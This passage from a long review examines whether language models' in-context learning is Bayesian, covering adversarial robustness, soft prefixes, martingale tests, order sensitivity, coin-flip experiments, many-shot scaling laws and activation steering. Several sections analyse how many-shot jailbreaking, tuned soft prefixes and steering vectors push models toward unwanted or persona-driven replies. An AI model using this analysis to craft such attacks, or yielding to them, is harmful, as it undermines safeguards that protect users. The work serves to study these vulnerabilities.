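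| Rule | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes rule | 2 | 20 | 0.2% | 77% |
| Robust Bayes rule | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1.9% | 6% |

The ordinary rule relies heavily on the second feature because that feature varies little, but a small shift can reverse it. A network that reproduced the ordinary rule perfectly would be wrong about three times in four under attack, so those errors would not be evidence against the Bayesian account.

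Kumano proved that a linear transformer trained on shifted questions approaches the robust Bayes error on new tasks as the numbers of training tasks and examples per prompt grow. For each new task, it needs only uncorrupted examples and no weight updates. With ordinary training, the transformer reaches the ordinary Bayes error, but if the informative features have at least two different variances, a gap to the robust Bayes error remains even with unlimited data.

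The theorem applies only to a narrow family of tasks, which all have the same means and variances and differ only by a rotation of the inputs. The attacker's shift must be smaller than the distance of each class mean from zero, since a larger shift could cancel the signal completely. The network needs at least as many layers as there are different variances among the informative features. The theorem also assumes that the attacker cannot change the examples, so it does not cover the false pairs that Anwar and colleagues used.

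The accuracy lost on unaltered questions does not disappear with more data. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of classes from existing image collections. On Caltech-256, training on attacked questions raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

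### The best prefix made of tokens

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) searched every possible prompt of coin flips up to a given length, for both exact Bayesian predictors and trained networks. In one experiment, the training coins landed heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, and the prompt had to make the predictor expect the 0.7 coin. The best prefix was always all heads. Each head adds 1.8 bits to the log-odds of the 0.7 coin, whereas that coin's typical flips add only about 0.8 bits each on average, because tails lower the log-odds. An all-heads prefix therefore persuades an exact Bayesian predictor fastest, even though ten heads in a row would be unusual for the 0.7 coin.

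A representative sample can even lead to a poor forecast. Suppose the target is a coin outside the training mixture that lands heads with probability 0.6. After six heads and four tails, the exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 0.69. After five heads and five tails it is 0.598, almost exactly right, because those flips give the two training coins posterior weights that make their average bias close to 0.6. Someone who didn't know the training distribution would have no reason to choose the second prompt.

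Searching for the best prompt was often unreliable even with these simple predictors. Wenliang and colleagues scored each prefix on a finite sample of target sequences, and the top-scoring prefix often changed with the sample because many prefixes were almost equally good. More data did not always help. A language model has far more possible prompts, so an attacker cannot be sure of finding the best one, and a failed search is weak evidence that no damaging prompt exists.

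In their study of prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on coins of every bias, then looked for the six-token prefix that best prepared them for a coin of bias 0.2. As expected, no six-token sequence made the networks optimal for that coin, because six flips are too few to determine its bias. After one head and five tails, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the predictor keeps adjusting its estimate as it reads more flips. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 would take about 400 flips.

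As mentioned earlier, no sequence of flips can prepare the ideal predictor for a coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, which would take a belief with two peaks. After h heads and t tails, a uniform prior gives a posterior whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

h · log(bias) + t · log(1 − bias).

Both terms curve downwards, so their sum can have only one peak. A balanced prefix makes this worse by concentrating the posterior around one half. After three heads, three tails and one more head, the exact forecast is 0.56, whereas a predictor built for the two coins would forecast 0.68 after its first head.

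Prompts can do more under other priors. If the prior contains just two coins, the predictor's belief keeps both peaks when the prefix supports them equally. A prompt usually narrows a predictor's belief, but an unusual one can widen it. For example, if the prior gives 99% to a fair coin and 1% to a coin that always lands tails, seven tails in a row leave the predictor almost evenly divided between them. Genewein and colleagues also show that for any computable distribution, there is a prompt that brings Solomonoff's mixture close to it. That prompt may have to be very long, and whether short ones exist is an open problem.

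### Vectors that correspond to no token

A network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Someone with access to the network's internals can skip this conversion and feed in any vectors directly. Genewein and colleagues used gradient descent to tune sequences of such vectors, called soft prefixes. Each prefix had six vectors of 128 numbers, whereas an ordinary token in these experiments only distinguishes heads from tails.

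For the single coin of bias 0.2, the soft prefix made both kinds of network predict optimally, which even the best six-token prefix had failed to do. Although tuned on sequences of 50 flips, it still worked almost as well after 200. The networks' internal activity moved outside its normal range but remained stable. More restricted vectors, which passed through the network's usual conversion step, did not produce optimal predictions.

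Bayes' rule cannot describe how the network processes such a prefix, because every component assigns probabilities only to heads and tails, and a vector that is neither has no likelihood under any of them. The reference predictor therefore has no forecast to compare with the network's. The network's later forecasts can still look Bayesian. A constant forecast of 0.2 lies within the range of the components, and an exact predictor would come close to it after hundreds of suitable flips. The soft prefix produced this confidence after six inputs that contained no flips, which testing only the later forecasts would not reveal.

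Soft prefixes also worked on an untrained transformer with random weights. With a tuned prefix, it predicted coins of every bias almost as well as the exact Bayesian predictor, and it came close to the best predictor for the two-coin mixture. Its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used for tuning. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The untrained transformer had never learned a distribution over coins, so the tuned prefix must have produced its nearly Bayesian predictions without updating a learned prior.

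Soft prefixes improved the predictions of networks trained on coins of every bias when the target was the mixture of two coins, but neither the transformer nor the LSTM reached the optimum. Lengthening the prefix from six vectors to 25 did not help, but adjusting the network's weights did. The trained networks behaved as if the proof that flips cannot produce a two-peaked belief also applied to arbitrary vectors, although it does not. Genewein and colleagues do not know how far such prefixes could reprogram a network in general.

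## Whether large language models update coherently on ordinary evidence

To tell whether an adversarial prompt makes a model's forecasts less Bayesian, researchers need to know how the model forecasts without one. If its forecasts violate Bayes' rule as badly after fifty ordinary coin flips as after an attack, the attack may not be the cause. Researchers have no reference Bayesian predictor for large models, so they have mostly given the models simple data and checked whether their forecasts are consistent with one another, as a Bayes mixture's would be.

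### Feeding a predictor its own forecasts

The martingale property requires a predictor's forecast to stay the same on average when the predictor reads samples of its own predictions. Suppose an exact Bayesian predictor has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten flips. Its forecast for heads is then 8/12, or 0.667. An experimenter draws an eleventh flip from that forecast and adds it to the record as if it were real. If the flip is heads, the forecast rises to 0.692, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.615. Heads is drawn two times in three, so the average forecast is still 0.667, as it should be, because the invented flip contains no information about the coin.

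A predictor with a constant error fails this test. Suppose it always adds 0.05 to the correct forecast of heads. The flips it generates then include too many heads, and it treats those flips as evidence. After 50 real flips, its average forecast rises by about 0.02 over 25 generated flips and by about 0.05 over 100, so an error that is too small to detect in a short run can be detectable in a long one.

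Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. In their motivating example, a drug company has results for the first 50 patients in a 100-patient clinical trial and asks a language model to simulate the other 50 to decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift, the simulated patients will change the company's conclusion without adding any information.

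For each dataset, they sampled many continuations from a model and calculated two statistics. The first measures drift in the average, and the second measures whether a generated result has the same relation to the next result as to later ones. They compared both with the range that a reference Bayesian predictor for that kind of data produces under the same procedure.

| Data | Examples observed | Examples invented | Result |
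|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of bias 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models generally within the range; GPT-4 outside it for 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records written as text | 80 | 40 | Deviations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In the patient records, 70% of people with a symptom have the disease, compared with 30% of people without it.

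Long runs are harder to interpret than short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model may occasionally stop treating the text as a list of coin flips. If the chance of this were 1% at each step, it would happen in 22% of runs with 25 steps and 63% of runs with 100. They therefore kept most runs short and removed outliers. The deviations on normally distributed data and patient records are better evidence against coherent updating, because they appeared in fairly short runs.

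Post-training may explain some of the results. On coins, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Of the three, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training. But GPT-3.5 was the only model in the table to pass the test on normally distributed data, although it deviated in other versions of that test.

Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were. They estimated the coin's bias from each invented run and measured the spread of the middle half of the estimates. For a Bayesian predictor, four times as many observed flips should roughly halve this spread. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are a poor guide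 to current models.

### A Bayesian predictor that fails the test

Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their hypothesis concerns exchangeable data, and their proof covers Bayesian models that treat the data as exchangeable. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, and a Bayesian predictor that accounts for this can fail the martingale test.

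Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and switches between the two with probability 0.02 before each flip. Suppose also that an exact Bayesian predictor using this rule assigns 95% probability to the coin being in the 0.8 state on the next flip. Its forecast of heads is 0.77 for that flip, 0.60 for the flip 25 places later and 0.50 for the flip 100 places later. If it generates the flips itself and updates on each one, its average forecast will drift from 0.77 towards 0.5. This drift is correct because the coin will probably have switched by the later flips.

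The test fails here because it compares forecasts for different flips. By the rules of probability, any autoregressive model's present forecast for a given future flip, such as the hundredth, equals the average of the forecasts it would later make for that flip after reading its own samples. The martingale test also requires the next flip and the hundredth to have the same forecast. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same restriction explicit. A transformer's forecasts have the standard form of a Bayes mixture over independent draws only if the transformer treats the data as exchangeable, and such mixtures are a special case of a wider class.

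Another version of the test avoids the restriction by following one proposition, so the order of examples doesn't matter. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to a model's beliefs before and after it reasons about a question. A Bayesian's belief may change during the reasoning, but the starting belief alone shouldn't predict the direction of the change. If confident beliefs tend to become more confident, for example, the score counts this as entrenchment.

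The exchangeability reply weakens the claim that the tested models cannot be Bayesian. The practical problem in the clinical trial remains, because the order of the patients is irrelevant by design and the company needs forecasts that ignore it. The reply also needs a stated model of how the source might change. Without one, a defender could attribute any drift to some mixture, which is the identifiability problem again.

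Models can also learn whether order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's answers in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier questions was irrelevant. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed across 50 random orders of those questions. In another experiment, each financial offer depended on the person's previous answer, so order mattered, and the predictions changed with it.

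### What order sensitivity costs

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) is the published reply that engages most directly with the martingale test. Transformers receive information about each token's position, so reordering the same examples changes the input. Chlon and colleagues therefore compare a model with the Bayesian predictor on average over random orders, instead of requiring a match for every order.

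The first version of their argument had serious problems. In a personal blog post, *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, Torrielli (2025) objected that the argument's central equation mixed two incompatible measures of information and that its formula for the size of the martingale violation had no valid derivation. The experiments recorded how much the log-probability of a single flip changed when the model saw one more earlier flip. This does not measure the martingale property, because an exact Bayesian predictor's forecast changes then too.

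Chlon and colleagues have since rewritten the paper and narrowed its claim, conceding that failures of exchangeability rule out an exact match with a Bayesian posterior. They argue that a model can still have nearly the same log loss as the Bayesian predictor, and they measure the difference. This is much easier to defend, because the extra log loss is the sum of the divergences between the two sets of forecasts, as in the earlier account of training.

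On coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts, averaged over orders, differed from the exact Bayesian forecast by 0.011 bits after four flips and by 0.002 bits after 256. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the difference was 0.116 bits after four examples. The result after 256 flips is weak evidence because by then almost any sensible way of counting gives the same answer. The early forecasts are more informative. After four flips, the model was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency of heads.

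These figures make the model look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use, because averaging forecasts over several orders lowers any predictor's log loss compared with a typical single order, and a user normally supplies only one. When Chlon and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and rearranged the flips, the forecasts of a model served through Microsoft's Azure platform varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 after 20 flips and 0.05 after 200. For a balanced set of flips, an exact predictor's uncertainty about the coin's bias would be about 0.10 after 20 flips and 0.04 after 200. The variation caused by order alone was therefore about as large as the uncertainty caused by limited data.

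They also gave every example the same position codes in Qwen2.5-7B, without changing the model's weights or the words in the prompt. The variance between orderings of the examples fell by a factor of 21, while the log loss on the coin task rose by only 0.02 nats. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. The position codes therefore cause most of the unwanted variation, but they are also necessary for tasks in which order matters.

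Small transformers trained from scratch on coin flips showed the same connection. Without position codes, the order of the flips changed their forecasts by no more than rounding error. With position codes, total regret against the Bayesian predictor over 200 flips still averaged only about 0.4 bits, but it was between one and two bits for the worst order the team sampled. An average over random orders is a poor guide to performance against an attacker, who can choose the order.

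Chlon and colleagues also found the count of heads in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity and tested whether the model used it. They copied the relevant part of the activity from one prompt into a second prompt with a different count. In one layer, this moved the second prompt's forecast about 88% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part had almost no effect. This is evidence that the model counts the flips, though it could turn the counts into forecasts by a rule that isn't Bayesian.

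Order had a smaller effect on ordinary questions. On a standard multiple-choice exam with eight worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 0.016 across different orderings of the examples. The effect of a hostile prompt would need to exceed this kind of background variation, which evidently depends on the task.

### Biased coins

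In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) separated a model's starting forecast from its response to evidence. They asked open models to predict a coin flip, using 50 different wordings of the question, before showing them any results. Every model favoured heads, some strongly.

Stating the coin's bias in the prompt, for instance that it lands on heads 20% of the time, had little effect on the predictions of base models, which have had no post-training. They still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. If the prompt states that a coin never lands on heads, a forecast of 70% heads is hard to attribute to a poor prior alone, because the statement should outweigh almost any prior belief about coins.

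Actual flips had more effect than statements. Three examples improved the forecasts considerably and more examples improved them further, but even 100 did not bring them to the coin's true bias. Model size made little difference. In the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), the largest model was often further from the correct forecast than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Most of the errors did fade as evidence accumulated, as errors from poor priors would. But poor priors would not explain how the models weighted recent flips when the coin changed.

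### Coins that change

In that experiment, Gupta and colleagues drew 50 flips from a coin of bias 0.75 and then 50 from a coin of bias 0.25. The models adapted faster than a predictor that assumes a single unchanging coin, which would end with a forecast near 0.5. To describe this, the team fitted a filter that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, the filter is the ordinary Bayesian predictor, and if γ is smaller, old flips lose influence over time.

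After many flips, the newest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the filter's forecast. The table lists this weight next to each fitted value.

| Model | γ, base version | Share of newest flip | γ, post-trained version | Share of newest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.91 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | – | – |
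| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 67% | – | – |

After 50 flips, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior gives the newest flip about 2% of the weight in its forecast. The fits imply that a single flip determines half or more of the forecast for four of these eight models, which would be far from how any predictor that expects a stable coin updates. A Bayesian predictor that expected frequent changes or streaks would also favour recent flips. But Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to sequences in which the coin did change, so the values may not describe how the models treat a stable coin.

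Every fitted γ is below one, which is more consistent with the fast adaptation Genewein and colleagues expect of language models than with the slow adaptation Feder and Urbanke expect.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found the same pattern with data from a die whose most frequent face changed after 50 rolls and a normal distribution whose mean changed from 2 to −2. Zhang and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. All of them discounted old evidence, and Zhang and colleagues report that the post-trained versions discounted it more. In the coin experiment, post-training had the opposite effect on Mistral, so this difference may depend on the task.

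Zhang and colleagues call the models proficient updaters because the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest is the gap between the filter and the true source. That gap is large for any filter just after a sudden change, so the model's share of the total is small. The percentage therefore shows that the filter describes the models better than it predicts the data, but not that the models' discounting was a good choice.

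The drift test of Falck and colleagues would not detect this kind of forgetting. Suppose a filter forecasts heads at 0.75 and gives the newest flip 10% of the weight. Its forecast rises to 0.775 if it samples heads and falls to 0.675 if it samples tails. It samples heads 75% of the time, so the average forecast stays at 0.75. Their measure of uncertainty is more sensitive to forgetting, because the uncertainty of a filter that keeps forgetting never shrinks to zero, however many flips it processes. Forgetting could therefore be one reason why uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

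Discounting also limits how much evidence a prompt can supply. With γ at 0.88, the filter's counts never total more than about eight flips, even after thousands of flips. The many-shot curves show whether the effect of repeated examples of an assistant's behaviour levels off in the same way.

### Evidence in words

The correct answer is easy to calculate for coin flips, but they are unlike most of the text a language model processes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested belief updates using ordinary statements. In one example, a speaker's favourite author could be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers to read social observers.

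They measured each model's log-odds between the two names with and without the evidence, and called the change the observed update. In separate prompts, they named each favourite author first and measured the probability the model then assigned to the statement about social observers. The log of the ratio between those two probabilities is the update that Bayes' rule requires. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding conversation, drawn from ten categories.

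The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Across the base models tested, from five families, it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of parameter count. In the Pythia family it rose from 0.51 at about 200 million parameters to 0.68 at 12 billion, although larger Pythia models had done no better on coins. Imran and colleagues note that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggest that the earlier measure may have penalized confident models.

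Updates can correlate highly with the required ones and still be the wrong size. Every model updated less than required, and the fitted slopes for the smallest and largest models in each family were between 0.30 and 0.48. In Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four multiplied them by only about 1.9 on the fitted line. Even in the largest Qwen model, a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction. Random error in the required updates would flatten the line and exaggerate the shortfall. If that error is independent of everything else, correcting for it could raise Llama's slope to about 0.84 at most, which is still below the correct slope of 1.

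Some of the mismatch may come from the design, because one prompt states the evidence before the name and the other states it afterwards. A coherent probability distribution over texts can give these two orders different probabilities, since people who name a favourite author and then explain the choice may not talk like people who begin with their general taste. The coefficient therefore measures updating together with the model's tendency to treat two differently ordered texts as the same claim. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) avoids this problem when it applies the coefficient to games, where the evidence is an opponent's move and the required update comes from the opponent's own probabilities for its moves.

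In work presented at a workshop, Imran and colleagues tested only base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The improvement with size is clear within that range, but their results cannot show whether it persists after post-training or continues in much larger models.

### Larger and newer models

More recent coin tests suggest that larger models make a different error, overreacting to the flips they see. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models 100 flips, one per conversation turn, from coins of bias 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and has them predict the next flip after each one. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently gave probabilities too close to zero or one.

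The wording of the question might explain part of this overconfidence. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess for any single flip is heads. A model post-trained to give its best answer may therefore put nearly all its probability on the word "heads", even if its estimate of the coin's bias is much lower. The test would then be measuring the model's choice of answer rather than its forecast.

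*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) extends this kind of testing to GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. It distinguishes a model's forecast from the amount of evidence supporting it, which can't be inferred from a single forecast. A Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 after one head and one tail, and also after 50 of each. One more head raises the first forecast to 0.60 but the second only to 0.505. Two models that give the same answer to an ordinary prompt may therefore respond very differently to added misleading evidence.

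## Long prompts with many examples

A many-shot prompt adds evidence one example at a time, so researchers can measure how much each example changes a model's forecast. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that enough examples of an unwanted behaviour can bring it back, and that the log loss on the unwanted reply falls as a power of the number of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) confirmed both findings in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the two-writer mixture gives an S-shaped curve, so it is unclear whether the measured curves reflect Bayesian updating.

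### Deriving the curve from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out what the curve should look like if a model is a Bayes mixture over a fixed set of tasks. They assume that all the examples in a prompt are equally informative. If a component gives one example a probability of p, it gives n of them a probability of p^n. The forecast for the next example is the probability of n + 1 examples divided by the probability of n:

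forecast = [sum of prior · p^(n+1)] / [sum of prior · p^n],

where both sums run over the components. For the two writers and four compliant replies, this gives 0.00359 / 0.00568, or 0.63, as in the earlier table.

The formula treats each example as one unit of evidence, but a language model reads an example token by token, and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with K · n, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the curve. With two components, the log-odds become

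prior log-odds + K · n · log(p₁/p₂).

If K were 0.5 in the two-writer example, each compliant reply would add one bit instead of two, and the odds would become even after 6.6 replies instead of 3.3. In tests on artificial data, K generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples carry more information. But K also makes the law easier to fit to data. A low value could mean that the examples contain little information or that the network gives too little weight to that information, and we can't determine which from the curve alone.

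The law also contains quantities that the curve does not show directly. With five tasks, there are 25 probabilities, one for each task's component assigns to an example from each task. At most five of them appear in the data, as the levels that the curves approach. To avoid overfitting, Arora and colleagues set groups of the hidden probabilities equal to one another, which reduces the number of fitted parameters from 31 to 16.

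### Fitting a curve and predicting the rest of it

They first tested the law on small transformers trained on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, using five hidden Markov models with equal priors. They compared it with a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The error in the table is the typical difference between the predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability.

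| Law | Fitted numbers for five tasks | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the last 95% from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian, with all probabilities free | 31 | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All the laws fit a complete curve about equally well, so a good fit is little evidence about which one is right. They differ more in how well they predict, and the Bayesian law predicts best. The last row weakens this result, because the same Bayesian formula predicts worst of all when its hidden probabilities are free. When those probabilities were grouped differently, the error was 0.060, hardly better than the power law's. The Bayesian law's success therefore depends on how Arora and colleagues simplified it as well as on Bayes' rule.

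The fitted priors are better evidence. They were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the known training distribution. The constants in a power law don't represent priors, so nobody can check them against the training data in this way.

Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The prompts came from two reasoning tests, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. The logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the other differences were not. The error varied much more between models than between laws. The Bayesian law's error was 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.29 for Gemma 2B.

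Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian account is compatible with the behaviour of real models, but they do not claim to have proved it. Rival curves also fit closely, which is not evidence against the account. In a mixture of two components, each component's weight is a logistic function of n, so a flexible S-shaped curve would fit even an exact Bayes mixture well. But because the rivals fit too, a good Bayesian fit does not support the account. A stronger test has to change the prior or the evidence separately and predict the result.

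### Changing the prior and the evidence separately

Bigelow and colleagues tried to do this with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. To build the vector, they subtracted the average activity on one set of texts from the average activity on a contrasting set. In their account, steering changes the prior of a concept, such as a personality, while examples add evidence for it:

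log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α).

Here m is the strength of the steering, b is the log-odds with no steering or examples, and N is the number of examples. The numbers a, b, γ and α come from fitting the model's answers. If α is zero, every example adds the same evidence, and if α is between zero and one, later examples add less. The target concept becomes the more probable one when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

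N* = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the concept's log-odds start at −10, a probability of about one in 22,000, and rise by 0.5 for each unit of evidence. The concept then needs 20 units to reach even odds. If α is zero, this takes 20 examples. If α is 0.5, N examples supply only √N units, so reaching even odds takes 400 examples. The first example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but the 400th adds only about 0.0125.

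| Starting log-odds | Examples needed, α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| −10 | 20 | 54 | 400 |
| −15 | 30 | 93 | 900 |

Lowering the starting log-odds from −10 to −15 raises the number of examples required by 10 when α is zero and by 500 when α is 0.5. When each further example provides less evidence, the required length grows faster than the logarithm of the prior, as noted in the discussion of Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

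The change in behaviour also becomes more gradual. At α = 0, the probability of the concept rises from 12% to 88% between the 16th and 24th examples. At α = 0.5, the same rise happens between the 256th and 576th examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples per prompt. Each example paired a question about whether the model would make a certain statement with the answer that fit a chosen personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at the others. The predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and the predicted and measured crossover points at 0.97. The correlations for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B also followed the formula but needed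 far fewer examples, often only a few, to take on a personality.

In these tests, the team held back steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the results do not show that the formula can predict the effect of prompts longer than those used to fit it. The team also chose behaviours that they expected to become almost certain within 128 examples. A high correlation mainly shows that the formula correctly predicts where the probability rises from low to high, and other S-shaped curves might do this too.

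The additive effect of steering may not need a Bayesian explanation. A language model calculates a score for each possible answer, and the log-odds between "yes" and "no" are the difference between their scores. In any smooth network, adding a small vector to the activity will change that difference roughly in proportion to the vector's size. If steering changes the model's prior, it should also shift the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. The measurements broadly agree with this, but a constant shift is hard to check where the probability is already close to zero or one.

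A change of prior can't explain the effects of strong steering. Strengthening the prior for a concept should push the matching answer towards certainty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personalities, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. Well beyond those ranges, the answers moved towards 50%, or chance, even after long prompts full of examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that large vectors push the network's activity outside the region where it represents beliefs in a simple way. Soft prefixes raise a similar problem.

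Both groups' successful fits used language models from 2024, so these fits are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Bigelow and colleagues also tried Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2025, but steering had no clear effect on it. They don't know whether the model represents beliefs in another way or whether their method of building the steering vectors failed.

### Why later examples add less

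Bayes' rule gives independent examples equal weight, and Bigelow and colleagues start from a likelihood with this property. They then multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), to match the power laws that others had measured. Under Bayes' rule, α should be zero for independent examples. They derive the discount by comparing the power law with the log loss of an ideal Bayesian learner, so it describes how far the model departs from a simple two-concept mixture, but fitting it can't show that the departure is rational.

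A Bayes mixture with a richer family of components could still produce a discount without any such adjustment. Suppose the "refuses" writer is replaced by a group of writers whose compliance rates differ but average one in five (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4). The rival writer always complies. The group gives N compliant replies in a row a probability of

24 / [(N+1)(N+2)(N+3)(N+4)].

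| Compliant replies | Evidence against a fixed rate of one in five (bits) | Evidence against the group (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 23 | 10 |
| 100 | 232 | 22 |

Evidence against the group accumulates more slowly after the first compliant replies because they shift weight to the group's more compliant members, which predict later replies almost as well as the rival does. This updating is exactly Bayesian, but it gives little protection because, after ten compliant replies, the group's own predicted probability of compliance is 0.73.

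With the "staged" writer, evidence also accumulates more slowly, but the forecast probability of compliance stays near one in four. Knowing that later examples count for less is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do.

If a mixture of writers is the right explanation, the evidence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so the fitted α should also rise with prompt length, from about 0.37 between one and ten examples to about 0.65 between ten and a hundred. If α stayed the same over a wide range of lengths, this explanation would be wrong.

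Redundant examples are another possible cause. Questions that test for one personality tend to resemble each other, so the fiftieth answer may add little to the first ten. If so, a prompt with more varied examples should have a lower α than an equally long prompt of near-duplicates.

Some of the slowdown could come from averaging. Bigelow and colleagues fit their formula to averages over 100 random prompts, and note that it describes averages better than individual results. Suppose half of the prompts change the model's answer abruptly at 10 examples and the other half at 40. The average probability stays at about 50% between those points, as if the evidence had stopped accumulating, although no single prompt behaves that way. Variation between prompts could raise the fitted α even if every example within a prompt added the same amount of evidence.

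Networks may also fail to use long prompts well. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measured this with small transformers that had to learn a curve from noisy points. Each curve was a sum of waves, and the network had to infer the number of frequencies. The transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the exact Bayesian predictor to reach easy accuracy targets, but about 45% more to reach the hardest one. The gap began at prompt lengths that the networks had seen in training, so unfamiliar length does not fully explain it. Larger networks and longer training prompts reduced the extra error but did not remove it.

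Joo and Klabjan explain the growing gap with a calculation. Suppose the ideal error after t examples is 1/√t and the network always adds 0.02. To bring the error down to 0.2, the ideal predictor needs 25 examples and the network needs 31. To bring it down to 0.05, the ideal predictor needs 400 and the network needs 1,111. The same added error therefore increases the number of examples needed by a larger factor as the target gets stricter. The calculation, like the theorem behind it, assumes that the extra error does not shrink to zero.

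This kind of shortfall would flatten a curve even if the examples were not redundant. But the measured 45% is small compared with the change from 20 to 400 examples in the calculation with α at 0.5. If the result applies to language models, which it may not, a large α would also need another cause.

The slowdown also does not look exactly like the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coins. That forgetting limits the total evidence a prompt can supply, while the term N^(1−α) has no such limit and fits the personality curves up to 128 examples. However, more evidence barely changes a probability that is already close to one, so we cannot tell from the curves whether evidence is still accumulating at that point.

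### Treating reward as evidence

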